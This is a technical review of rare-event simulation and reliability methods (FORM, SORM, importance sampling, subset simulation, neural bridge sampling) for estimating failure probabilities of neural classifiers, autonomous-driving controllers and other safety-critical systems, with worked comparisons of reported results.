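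Each method had 10,000 samples. Brute-force Monte Carlo produced no crashes at any setting, so there is no reference value. Zero crashes in 10,000 runs suggest only that the crash probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁴.

The Deep-PrAE bounds were consistent with the other estimates, but far apart. Arief and colleagues report tightness of 10⁻² for Deep-PrAE and 10⁻⁶ for the lazy learner. These figures appear to be ratios of the lower bound to the upper bound, which would mean that the Deep-PrAE bounds differ by a factor of about 100 and the lazy learner's by about a million. At γ = 1, the Deep-PrAE upper bound used 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the lazy learner, and finding the 42 took a quarter of the time.

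A factor of 100 may be good enough to show that a system meets a target with a large margin, but it is too wide to compare two versions of the same controller, whose failure probabilities might differ by 20%.

Collecting more first-stage samples would narrow the gap slowly. The theory ensures that the boxes include every safe run that would stay safe if all its inputs increased by a margin t. Apart from a logarithmic factor, t shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d the number of inputs. Halving t therefore takes about four times as many samples with two inputs and about 33,000 times as many with 15. This is a worst-case result, and the network may do better in practice, but it explains why a bound that relies on boxes becomes loose in high dimensions.

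Arief and colleagues also estimate that Deep-PrAE could assess whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ with 1,000 simulation runs in about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for brute force. The estimate would have a relative error of about 1%, but this covers only the sampling error in the probability of the learned set. It doesn't include the gap between that probability and the true set's, which could be a factor of 100. The comparison is therefore between the time needed for a loose bound and the time needed for an accurate estimate.

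It is also uncertain whether the guarantee applies to this test. Arief and colleagues support monotonicity with plots that vary two of the first five inputs at a time and hold all the others fixed. All the plots look monotone, but they cover a small part of a 15-dimensional space, and elsewhere they describe the task only as close to monotone. Monotonicity could fail, for example, if harder early braking by the lead driver slows the following car and makes a later braking manoeuvre less dangerous.

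### From a bound to a direct estimate

The upper bound is loose because the last step counts every run in the learned failure set as a failure. Arief and colleagues also tried a version that samples around the same dominating points but uses the real simulator to check whether each sample fails. This is the approach that worked in the traffic-jam study, and it removes the bias introduced by the learned set. If the learned set contains all the true failures, the weights are also limited. But the limit depends on the learned set's nearest point to the origin, which can be much closer than any real failure, and the estimate may then need many more runs.

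In the two-input problem, this version was as accurate as the well-chosen cross-entropy mixture. In the driving test, this version and a cross-entropy mixture with 64 components both gave higher estimates than multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method with one normal density. Arief and colleagues infer that the two lower estimates were too low. This is plausible because missing a failure region lowers an estimate, but there was no reference value to confirm it.

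The group's later Deep Importance Sampling (2022) also estimates the failure probability directly instead of giving an upper bound. Its claimed 43-fold saving over naive Monte Carlo, at a relative error of 10%, is modest for rare-event sampling. With a flat boundary, ordinary design-point sampling already saves this much when the failure probability is about 0.8%. The claimed saving may therefore reflect a fairly common failure more than a weakness in the method, but it is little evidence of how the method performs on one-in-a-million failures.

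New samplers for problems with several failure regions continue to appear, including those of Helal and Elvira (2025) and Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026). No published study seems to compare either with dominating points on a driving scenario. Unlike the mixed integer search, a sampler that can only run the simulator can't prove that it has found every failure region.

### Does every point matter?

The standard theory requires a centre at every dominating point, because missing one can make the variance very large. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that this requirement is often too strict. All four authors also worked on Deep-PrAE, so this is a disagreement about criteria within one group.

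They start from the premise that an analyst wants an estimate close to the true probability in the study actually carried out. A small variance is sufficient for this but not necessary, because an event that will almost never occur can make the variance huge. An example is a sample drawn from a distribution centred on one failure region but landing in another.

The two criteria can give very different results even with one normal input. Suppose failure occurs above 4 or below −6, and the analyst samples only around 4. The missed region holds 0.003% of the failure probability, so an estimate that omits it is practically exact after a few hundred runs. But under the variance formula, reaching 10% accuracy takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs, almost entirely because of samples below −6, which have a probability of less than 10⁻²³ per draw.

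Bai and colleagues therefore propose probabilistic efficiency, which requires the estimate to be close to the true value with high probability, using a number of samples that grows less than exponentially as failures become rarer. They prove that sampling around only the most significant dominating points meets this criterion under standard large-deviations assumptions, so one centre is enough when a single point is nearest.

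The proof concerns a limit in which all failure regions move away from the origin in proportion. If one region is 10% farther away than another, its share of the failure probability shrinks to zero in this limit, but slowly. For two flat, well-separated regions, the farther one contributes 38% of the failure probability at distances of 2 and 2.2, 15% at 4 and 4.4, and 2% at 6 and 6.6. Most failure probabilities of interest in driving correspond to distances between about 3 and 6, where a region 10% farther away can still matter.

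With the nearest region at a distance of 4, the cost of missing a second one falls quickly as that region moves outward:

| Distance of the missed region | Share of the failure probability missed |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 50% |
| 4.1 | 39% |
| 4.5 | 10% |
| 5.0 | 0.9% |
| 5.5 | 0.06% |

Bai and colleagues are right about the last two rows, where the missing share is smaller than the usual sampling error. The stricter criterion is appropriate for the first two rows, especially when the missed region is the nearest one, as in the braking example.

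The number of missed points matters too. Suppose one region lies at a distance of 4 and 216 others at 4.5, with little overlap. Each distant region holds about a tenth as much probability as the nearest one, but together they hold 23 times as much. A classifier with 217 dominating points, like the one in the telescope experiment, could be in this position, so keeping only the nearest point would be risky.

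An analyst also has to know that any missed points are minor, which a gradient search does not establish. The mixed integer search returns points in order of distance, so an analyst who stops early knows that every uncovered failure lies at least as far out as the last point found. If that point is at a distance of 5, the uncovered failures have a total probability of at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ with two inputs and 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ with four. With the 12 inputs of the traffic-jam scenario, the bound is 1.5%, which is too large to be useful.

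Bai and colleagues present their criterion as a complement to the older one, for problems where finding every dominating point is infeasible. They still consider it safer to find them all when that is feasible.

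## FORM, SORM and gradient-based sampling on learned networks and controllers

Bai and colleagues searched for the dominating points of a ReLU network by mixed integer programming, which let them prove that they had found every one but becomes too slow for large networks. A gradient search gives no such proof, but it works on networks of almost any size because automatic differentiation computes gradients quickly. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) compares FORM and SORM with sampling methods on trained image classifiers.

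In this kind of test, the analyst takes an image that the network classifies correctly, adds random noise to every pixel and estimates how often the label changes. The limit-state function is the lead of the correct class:

g(x) = z_c(x) − (largest z_j(x) among the other classes)

Here z_j is the network's raw score for class j, and c is the correct class. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring robustness by the probability that the correct class loses its lead in score. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use the same definition and call the probability generally intractable to compute directly. It applies to one image and one noise distribution, so each test image has its own failure probability.

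### An adversarial attack as a design-point search

An adversarial attack looks for a small change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Zhang and colleagues write the general problem as minimizing the distance from the original image, subject to a wrong label. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in every pixel, the coordinates of standard normal space are the pixel changes divided by σ. The shortest misclassifying change then gives the design point:

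β = (Euclidean length of the shortest misclassifying change) / σ

If that length is 1 and σ is 0.2, the reliability index is 5 and FORM gives a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

*Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), an open-source package from the French defence and electronics company Thales, lets users find the most probable failure point with either a Newton search or an attack from the Foolbox library, then use that point for FORM or importance sampling. The package does not list SORM among its estimators.

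Many attacks solve a slightly different problem. Some limit the largest change to any one pixel instead of the Euclidean length, so the point they return can lie well beyond the nearest failure. Uniform noise also moves the design point. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, convert a standard normal input u into uniform noise between −ε and ε by

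pixel change = ε (2Φ(u) − 1)

Changing 100 pixels by half the limit requires u = 0.67 in each, a total distance of 6.7. Making the same total change with 50 pixels would push each to the limit, which is infinitely far away in standard normal space. The attack therefore has to measure distance in u, not in pixel values.

An attack may also stop at a failure that is farther out than the nearest one. If it stops at a distance of 5.5 when the nearest failure is at 5, FORM underestimates the failure probability by a factor of 15. Tit and colleagues point out that attacks can miss adversarial examples, and that a successful attack doesn't show whether its example is isolated or part of a large failure region.

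A classifier with ten classes has nine wrong labels, each with at least one potential failure region. *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023) describes FORM and SORM as poorly suited to systems like this, with several limit states. An analyst could run one attack for each wrong label and centre a sampling density on each result. That would take nine attacks here and 999 for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, and it could still miss a second failure region for the same label.

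Tit and Furon used adversarial attacks to guide importance sampling and compared the results with FORM, SORM and the cross-entropy method. They tested networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 input values) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs, 3,072 input values). They report accurate estimates for a variety of models, but acknowledge that the method depends on the attacks being effective and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet's. The abstract gives no failure probabilities, errors against Monte Carlo or counts of network calls, so it doesn't show how far FORM and SORM were from the true values or how much computation the new method saved.

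### Why many inputs cause trouble

Tit (2024), in *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Rennes, also stresses that traditional reliability methods are hard to apply to high-dimensional data. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so typical noise in standard normal space lies about 388 from the origin, compared with 28 for an MNIST digit. In both cases, a design point at a distance of 5 is much closer to the origin than typical noise is.

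This explains why a network can be easy to attack and still rarely fail under random noise. On MNIST, the shortest misclassifying change in this example is less than a fifth as long as typical noise. But random noise spreads over 784 directions, and if the boundary is flat, only the component towards the design point affects the label. Tit and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result that, with d inputs, an attack needs roughly 1/√d as much perturbation as random noise does to change the label.

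The failures are spread just as widely along the boundary, so even a slight bend away from FORM's plane can change the failure probability greatly. The following calculation assumes a parabola-shaped boundary at a distance of 5, with the same curvature k towards the origin in every direction:

| Inputs | Curvature k | FORM | SORM | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.001 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
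| 784 | 0.005 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 150,528 | 0.0001 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | above 1 | 99% |

On MNIST, SORM corrects FORM almost perfectly at the smallest curvature. At five times that curvature, FORM is too low by a factor of more than 4,000 and SORM is too high by a factor of nearly five. In the ImageNet case, the SORM formula gives a value in the billions, which can't be a probability. The boundary's radius of curvature is 10,000, so it looks flat near the design point, but at a distance of 388 along the boundary it has bent back by 7.5, past the origin. Almost every noisy image is therefore misclassified, although the clean image is safe and no failure lies within a distance of 5 from it.

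Trained networks can curve in opposite ways along different directions, and these curvatures partly cancel. But even a small average curvature makes FORM useless. Measuring it would take about 308,000 distinct second derivatives for an MNIST network and 11 billion for an ImageNet network. If the network uses ReLUs, automatic differentiation would return zero for all of them.

Importance sampling needs an accurate centre but not the curvature. In the earlier calculations for the traffic-jam scenario, moving the centre half a standard deviation towards or away from the origin hardly mattered. Sideways errors matter more because every input can contribute to them. If the boundary is flat and the centre lies a distance t to the side of the design point, the mean squared weight grows by a factor of exp(t²).

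On MNIST, an error of 0.1 in each of the 783 sideways directions gives t² = 7.8, which at β = 5 raises the number of runs needed for 10% accuracy from about 570 to 1.7 million. On ImageNet, an error of 0.01 in each direction raises the number of runs to about 2.3 billion, more than the 350 million needed by brute force. This may be why Tit and Furon's method depends heavily on the attack and fails on ImageNet-sized inputs. Webb and colleagues had already rejected importance sampling for neural networks because it scales poorly with the number of inputs.

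### Gradients without a design point

Webb and colleagues used adaptive multilevel splitting instead, which at each threshold keeps the samples that pass and makes random changes to copies of them. They had to add a stopping rule for networks that never fail under the chosen noise, because the algorithm would otherwise tighten its thresholds forever. A design-point search has the same difficulty, since there is no nearest failure to find if the network never fails.

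Tit and colleagues (2023) kept the gradual approach but used gradients to move the samples. They replaced the strict thresholds with a series of smooth densities:

π_λ(u) ∝ φ(u) × exp(−λ max(g(u), 0))

With λ = 0, this is the ordinary noise distribution. As λ grows, the density shifts towards misclassified images, and in the limit it contains only those. At each stage, the algorithm does three things:

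1. It raises λ by an amount that keeps enough of the samples useful.
2. It removes samples at random, most often those with large margins, and replaces them with copies of the survivors.
3. It moves every sample by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the sample as a ball rolling over a landscape and uses the gradient as the slope.

Each increase in λ shrinks the total weight of the distribution by a factor that the algorithm estimates from the samples. The product of these factors is the failure probability. The estimate is unbiased, and the method requires no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It also does not need to weight samples from one distant centre, because consecutive densities differ only slightly.

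The first test used a linear margin with known failure probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². The gradient-based versions did better than those without gradients, particularly for the rarer failure. The plotted budgets were tens to hundreds of thousands of calls. The test did not include FORM, which would have been exact after a single gradient because the boundary is a plane. Sampling around the design point would have reached 10% accuracy in about 540 calls for 10⁻⁶ and 810 for 10⁻¹², whatever the number of inputs. FORM is therefore hard to improve on when the boundary is flat, and the case for the newer method depends on the trained networks.

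Tit and colleagues tested three of these. One was an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each, and the other two, MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, classify ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the reliability index at which FORM would return the same probability:

| Network | Uniform noise | Reference failure probability | Matching index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | ±0.15 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.1 |
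| MNIST network | ±0.18 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | ±0.13 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.5 |
| ResNet18 | ±0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.6 |

On MNIST, widening the noise by a fifth raised the failure probability by a factor of about 600 million. An error in the assumed noise can therefore matter far more than the choice of estimator.

At the narrower noise level, the splitting method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500 random moves per stage to reach the reference value, and with fewer its estimates were much too low. The gradient-based method needed ten moves, and its estimates varied much less. On ResNet18, splitting returned a failure probability of zero even at its largest settings. The gradient-based versions gave usable estimates on both ImageNet networks within a few hundred thousand calls, counting each gradient as two calls. At least some gradient methods can therefore handle large inputs,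 though the ImageNet evidence comes from only one photograph per network.

The study's reference values are a weakness. For MNIST, they come from much larger runs of the same gradient-based method, so comparing results with them would not reveal an error shared by all its runs. The other methods did converge to the same values when given enough moves, which makes such an error less likely. Brute force would have been a better check at the wider noise level, where it needs about 6 × 10⁸ network calls for 10% accuracy. One graphics processor could probably run a network this small on that many images within an hour.

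Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train the network to make the failure probability smaller. They derive a form of Markov's inequality, which bounds the failure probability by the average training loss under noise divided by the smallest loss of any misclassified image. With the usual cross-entropy loss, that smallest loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 99.9% on typical noisy images has an average loss of about 0.001, so the bound can be as high as 0.14%. The bound may be a useful training target, but it can't confirm that failures are as rare as one in a million.

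### Neural bridge sampling on closed-loop systems

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) had already used the same exponential penalty and Hamiltonian moves on complete simulations. The main differences are that its method estimates the factor between neighbouring densities from samples of both, using a "bridge" density that overlaps the two, and that it trains a neural network at each stage to map the current samples onto a standard normal distribution. This mapping makes the samples easier to move and the factors easier to estimate.

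The number of stages grows with the logarithm of the failure probability, and in theory the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of that logarithm. Going from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ would then take four times as many runs, while brute force would take 10,000 times as many. The proof assumes many samples, and enough moves at every stage for them to spread over the whole density. If the samples don't reach a separate failure region, the estimate can still be too low.

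A small artificial problem from the study shows what can happen to a design-point search. There are two standard normal inputs, and

G(u) = 3 − min(|u₁|, u₂)

Failure requires u₂ ≥ 3 and |u₁| ≥ 3, which has probability 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. The two design points are (3, 3) and (−3, 3). If the standard search starts at (1, 2), where G depends only on u₁, the first update jumps to (3, 0). There G depends only on u₂, so the next update jumps to (0, 3). The slope with respect to u₁ is undefined at that point, so the search either breaks down or jumps to (±3, 0) and repeats the cycle without ever reaching a failure.

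If the analyst knows the two points and samples around both, about 3,600 runs would match the 7% error that neural bridge sampling reached with at least 50,000. FORM still does badly at these points because they are corners. It gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for each, and their sum is six times the true probability. Sinha and colleagues also show that only pushing samples down the gradient, as an attack does, piles them up along two lines. Correcting the estimate for this distortion would require second derivatives, which Hamiltonian moves don't need.

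They then tested a mountain-climbing car, two rocket designs and two racing agents. Every method received the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator runs depending on the problem. The errors below are square roots of the mean squared relative error over ten trials:

| System | Inputs | Failure probability | Neural bridge sampling | Multilevel splitting | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
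| MountainCar | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 31% | 74% | 49% |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 18% | 105% |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9% | 12% | 29% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 24 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 48% | 101% | 104% |
| WorldModelRacer | 24 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 35% | 90% | 98% |

### A verified controller that still fails

MountainCar is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Other researchers had formally verified a neural controller for it, proving that the car earns a reward above 90 from every starting position in a given range if it starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small normally distributed starting velocity. The proof was still correct, but it covered only a velocity of exactly zero, which is a line in the two-dimensional set of starting conditions and has probability zero under the new distribution. 50 million Monte Carlo runs gave a failure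 probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

The failure region is extremely irregular, with strongly curved edges. Splitting and a version of bridge sampling without the neural mapping both did worse than Monte Carlo on this problem, but ten trials are too few to be confident in that ranking. By the binomial formula, 100,000 Monte Carlo runs should have an error of about 79% at this failure probability, so the reported 49% was probably low by chance. Neural bridge sampling had an error of 31%, which is lower than both figures but still large for a problem with two inputs.

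A plane or parabola at one design point would probably fit such a region badly. Importance sampling could correct for the shape if its samples are centred close enough to all the important parts of the region.

### Rockets and racing agents

The rocket problem uses a conventional control law instead of a neural network. Its 100 inputs describe wind gusts during the descent, and a run fails if the rocket lands more than 15 m from the centre of the pad. The target was a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, and both designs, Rocket 1 and Rocket 2, exceeded it. Neural bridge sampling was accurate enough to show this for both, but Monte Carlo with the same budget could show it with confidence only for Rocket 2. For Rocket 1, Monte Carlo would need about 4.3 million runs to match neural bridge sampling's 10% error, at least 43 times the budget.

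These savings don't account for the extra computation that gradients take, because Sinha and colleagues count a run that returns both the margin and its gradient as one query. Dawson and Fan found that such runs typically took two to three times as long as runs that return only the margin. At that rate, computing time would fall by a factor of at least 14 for Rocket 1, but possibly by as little as 1.8 for Rocket 2.

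Gusts at high and medium altitude dominate the rocket failures. Rocket 2's failures are more concentrated than Rocket 1's, so it is the better candidate for a single design point. If its failure boundary were nearly flat, a search with a few gradient runs followed by several hundred samples could replace the full budget. With 100 inputs, though, the sideways errors described above could easily cancel this saving.

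CarRacing is a driving game in which the two neural agents receive images of the track. The 24 inputs determine the track's shape, and failure means a reward of at most 150, whereas the agents average about 900. The simulation contains a rendering engine that doesn't readily provide gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, the model behind Kriging, and used its gradients to move the samples. The margins used in the estimates still came from the simulator, so an inaccurate surrogate would slow the sampling but wouldn't change which tracks count as failures.

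AttentionAgentRacer had a slightly higher average reward than WorldModelRacer (903 compared with 899) but failed more than twice as often. Neural bridge sampling distinguished the two agents, which Monte Carlo could not do with the same budget. But it improved only slightly on Monte Carlo for AttentionAgentRacer, where about 175,000 Monte Carlo runs would give the same 48% error.

The reference values are also rough. A run takes up to a minute, so Sinha and colleagues used only 2 million Monte Carlo runs, which correspond to about 50 failures for AttentionAgentRacer and 19 for WorldModelRacer. The references therefore have standard errors of about 14% and 23%. The errors in the table for these agents measure only the variation between trials, so they would not show whether an estimate was consistently too low.

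Sinha and colleagues' plots of the failures show two groups for AttentionAgentRacer and one for WorldModelRacer. The plots use a looser reward limit of 225 and reduce the 24 inputs to two dimensions, so the number of separate regions at the limit of 150 is uncertain. Comparing the agents with one design point each could still be misleading. If two regions contributed equally to AttentionAgentRacer's failures, an analyst who found only one would estimate a failure probability of about 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, and most of the agent's disadvantage relative to WorldModelRacer would disappear.

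### From classifiers to controllers

Sinha and colleagues didn't compute a reliability index for any of these systems, and Dawson and Fan didn't compute one for their neural F-16 controller. No FORM or SORM estimate for a neural controller in closed loop has turned up in later work, including from 2025 and 2026, although a targeted search of the aerospace and robotics literature might find one. The accuracy of both methods on such controllers is therefore unknown.

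Webb and colleagues illustrate their measure with a collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and its output is one of five steering decisions. An analyst could search for the nearest input that produces an unsafe decision, just as for an image classifier. But this search would give only the probability of an unsafe decision at one moment. The aircraft may recover with its next decision, or it may collide after a series of decisions that each looked acceptable. Only a closed-loop simulation can distinguish these cases.

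The effect of dimension does carry over, because it depends on the number of inputs and the shape of the boundary, regardless of what produces the margin. For a controller with 200 random disturbances, correcting for a curvature of 0.005 in every direction at β = 4 multiplies the FORM estimate by about 7.5. If four scenario parameters describe the same situation, the factor is only 1.03. The ImageNet failure therefore doesn't rule out FORM for a cut-in with a few parameters, but it does justify caution when every time step adds a new random input.

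The smooth margins and easily computed gradients of classifiers don't carry over to closed-loop controllers. A classifier's scores change continuously with its inputs, whereas a closed-loop margin can jump when emergency braking triggers or become flat when a command reaches its limit. Computation also takes far longer. At a minute each, 100,000 runs take a single processor 69 days. A controller has no list of wrong labels to target one by one, so the analyst has even less guidance about where to look for further failure regions.

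MountainCar would make a good first test of FORM and SORM on a neural controller. It has only two inputs, its failure probability is already known accurately from brute force, and an analyst could map the entire failure boundary to check whether the search had missed anything.

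## How rival methods did on driving scenarios

A test on MountainCar would show how accurate FORM and SORM are, but an analyst also needs to know whether a design-point search saves more runs than the alternatives. Studies of those alternatives often overstate the savings, because some leave out the runs used to find the failures and others compare a rough estimate with a very precise reference. It is fairer to compare a method's error with the error brute force would have with the same total number of runs.

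### Subset simulation on cut-ins

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of more common steps:

1. Draw N parameter sets from the real distribution and run the simulator on each.
2. Keep the 10% of runs with the smallest margin g. The largest g among them becomes the threshold.
3. Start a chain of small random changes from each run kept. The chain follows the real distribution but rejects any change that takes g above the threshold. Continue until there are N runs again.
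4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the runs fail.

The failure probability is the product of the fractions, so a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six levels. The method needs no gradients, but it needs a margin that can rank safe runs.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues applied it to cut-ins with 15 parameters. Twelve describe the other vehicle's path, and the rest are the duration and the automated car's starting speed and lateral position. The parameter distribution comes from 12,443 recorded cut-ins. The software under test was an adaptive cruise control with emergency braking, with its sensing range limited to 30 m to simulate a partial sensor failure. Without this limit, a Monte Carlo reference would have taken billions of runs.

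The study estimated the probability of injury, not just of a collision. Its search moved through levels toward high impact speeds. It then averaged the injury risk over the runs at each level, weighted by the probability of that level, so one search gave estimates for both serious and critical injuries. The study repeated the search 36 times, at about 96,000 runs each, and compared the results with those from 193 million Monte Carlo runs.

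The subset simulation estimates were much too high. For serious or worse injuries, they averaged 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ from Monte Carlo. For critical or worse injuries, the values were 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁷. The 36 estimates had a standard deviation of only 12–13% of their mean, so an analyst without the Monte Carlo reference would have had no reason to doubt them.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest that the injury curves may explain the gap, since brute force never produced the most violent crashes, those with at least a 40% risk of critical injury. But with no such crash in 193 million runs, the probability of one is almost certainly below 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 1% of the gap for critical injuries. The weights are another possible cause. The published formula assumes that 10% of runs pass at every level, but only 5% passed at the first. If the program made the same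 assumption, the estimates would be about double what they should be, which would still leave factors of 1.6 and 2.1 unexplained.

The claimed saving of more than three orders of magnitude is in the number of runs and doesn't account for accuracy. With 96,000 runs, brute force would have had an error of at most 125% for serious injuries, compared with about 220% for subset simulation. But subset simulation's error was on the safe side, and the method produced thousands of severe crashes to study, whereas 96,000 random runs would have contained very few.

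Some of those crashes began with the other car almost in the automated car's lane, because the fitted distribution doesn't restrict its starting position to the adjacent lane. A design-point search would have the same problem, since it also searches for failures anywhere the distribution allows.

### Splitting the parameter space

Henning-Günther and colleagues tested their method, which divides the parameter space into cells instead of following gradients, on a braking scenario. A car with adaptive cruise control follows another 1.5 s behind. The lead car brakes from a speed between 24 and 32 m/s to one between 15 and 20 m/s, both uniformly distributed. A run fails if the gap falls more than 12.75 m below the cruise control's target. At 20 m/s the target is 30 m, so a failed run can still leave 17 m between the cars.

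The search uses 150 of the 1,000 runs and leaves the smallest cells around the most critical runs. The other 850 runs come from a mixture of uniform densities, one for each cell. No cell's share of the draws is more than twice another's, whatever their sizes, so the sampling is densest where the cells are smallest. The method needs a graded measure of how critical a run is and a simulator that always gives the same result for the same parameters.

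All 40 repetitions of the method produced at least one failure, while most Monte Carlo batches of 1,000 runs produced none. This scenario had no larger Monte Carlo reference, so the true error is unknown. The published confidence interval for one batch is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.8 × 10⁻⁵, which implies a failure probability near 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ and a coefficient of variation of about 27%. Brute force would need about 210,000 runs to match that coefficient of variation.

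A mathematical test function with two inputs and several peaks provides better evidence of accuracy, with a reference from 10⁸ samples for comparison. With 10,000 runs, the method had a smaller average error than Monte Carlo at all three failure probabilities tested, from 2.3% down to 9.4 × 10⁻⁵.

With two more parameters in the braking scenario, the time gap and the maximum deceleration, one of 20 repetitions had such a large variance that the average variance was higher than for Monte Carlo, although the median was considerably lower. Henning-Günther and colleagues treat this as a general problem of importance sampling. The cause is probably the same as in the braking example with a missing centre, where a failure in a thinly sampled area gets a very large weight.

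The two-parameter version would probably suit a design-point search. Harder braking should be more dangerous, so the failures should lie in the corner with the highest starting speed and the lowest final speed. Suppose they fill a small triangle there with a probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The design point is then 3.58 from the origin, and FORM gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is too high by a factor of 2.7 because the boundary bends away from the origin. Sampling around the design point would correct this and reach 10% accuracy in about 900 runs. Sampling from the cells would take about 6,300 runs at the rate implied by the published interval. Nobody has run this comparison, and its result depends on the assumed triangle.

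### Cross-entropy sampling in motorway traffic

Jesenski's (2026) thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Simulation-based Methods for the Validation of Highly Automated Driving*, tested importance sampling in much busier traffic. Each run starts from a recorded motorway scene and lasts 12 seconds. A scene with 25 vehicles has 275 random inputs (11 behaviour parameters per vehicle), plus random changes in acceleration at every time step.

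The cross-entropy method would normally fit a sampling density for all 275 inputs, which in Jesenski's setup means adjusting 2,475 parameters. Jesenski changed the distributions of only three inputs: the desired speeds of the next two drivers ahead and the reaction time of the driver behind. The other inputs kept their real distributions, so they cancelled out of the weights.

The method needs no gradients, but Jesenski stresses that it needs more than a pass/fail result, because each round of fitting depends on knowing which runs came closest to failure. Closeness to failure is measured by how far the vehicles have cut into the minimum distances set by responsibility-sensitive safety, a published set of rules for safe driving.

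The estimated collision probability was 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ per run. According to Jesenski, 6,086 runs from the fitted density were as accurate as 650,000 brute-force runs, a 107-fold reduction. This excludes the 70,000 runs used to fit the density over five rounds. With those included, the reduction at that accuracy is about 8.5-fold. It rises to about 67-fold for all 120,000 runs that Jesenski drew from the fitted density, because the density has to be fitted only once.

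Jesenski plots the two estimates together but does not state their difference. At this collision probability, 650,000 runs would contain about 39 collisions, so the reference has a standard error of about 16%. Those runs took 8.4 days on a four-core processor.

Most of the collisions in the sample were not the automated car's fault. Typically, it braked for a slow car and the driver behind reacted too late. Jesenski therefore defined a stricter margin that also considers whether the automated car responded as the rules require. With this margin, the failure probability fell to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, about a twentieth of the original. Brute force produced only two such failures in 400,000 runs, too few to give a useful reference for this estimate.

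One weakness of the method is the choice of which inputs to change. Jesenski found that it typically underestimated the collision rate when the starting positions mattered but kept their original distribution. The first experiments therefore counted collisions only after the traffic had had time to settle into a safer state. A later version used a statistical model of the starting positions, changed seven inputs, and gave a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ for collisions with the car ahead. The reported saving was 110-fold, or about fivefold with the fitting included.

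Jesenski also warns that later rounds are unlikely to find a dangerous area that the early rounds missed. To reduce this risk, some samples in each fitting round come from a uniform density.

### Low-rank mixtures for many inputs

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) studies systems with 40 to 202 inputs. One is an F-16 with disturbances at every time step, which raises the same difficulty as a long driving simulation, though none of the systems is a road vehicle.

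An ordinary mixture of normal densities is hard to fit with 202 inputs, because each component has 20,503 distinct variances and covariances. Kruse and colleagues let each component's spread vary freely in only eight directions and kept it equal in all the others. They fitted the mixtures with the cross-entropy method and with a sequential method that moves samples towards failure through random changes. Both methods need a continuous margin but no gradients.

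One test problem has four flat failure boundaries, each 3.5 from the origin. With 60 inputs and 30,000 runs, the low-rank cross-entropy estimates averaged within 0.5% of the exact failure probability of 9.3 × 10⁻⁴, while the ordinary mixture's estimates were more than 99% too low. FORM at the four design points also gives almost exactly the right answer, and about 5,400 samples around those points would give the same 2.7% scatter as the low-rank estimates.

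The F-16 was much harder. It starts in a dive, and its two attitude sensors drift at random while an automatic system tries to pull it up. The reference probability of a stall or a ground collision is 6.1 × 10⁻⁴. After about 69,000 runs, the low-rank cross-entropy estimates were 49% too low on average, with a standard deviation of 62% of the reference. With the same number of runs, brute force would produce about 42 failures and have an error of only 15%. The ordinary mixtures sampled stalls but no ground collisions, and their estimates were close to zero.

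### The results side by side

The run counts in this table include any runs used for search or fitting. Errors marked "reference" are root-mean-square differences from a Monte Carlo estimate. Errors marked "own samples" are calculated from the reported scatter of the method's samples, so they would not reflect a failure region that the method missed.

| Method and test | Random inputs | Failure probability | Runs | Error | Basis of the error | Brute-force error with the same runs |
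|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation, cut-in, serious injury | 15 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 96,000 | 220% | reference | up to 125% |
| Subset simulation, cut-in, critical injury | 15 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 96,000 | 320% | reference | up to 440% |
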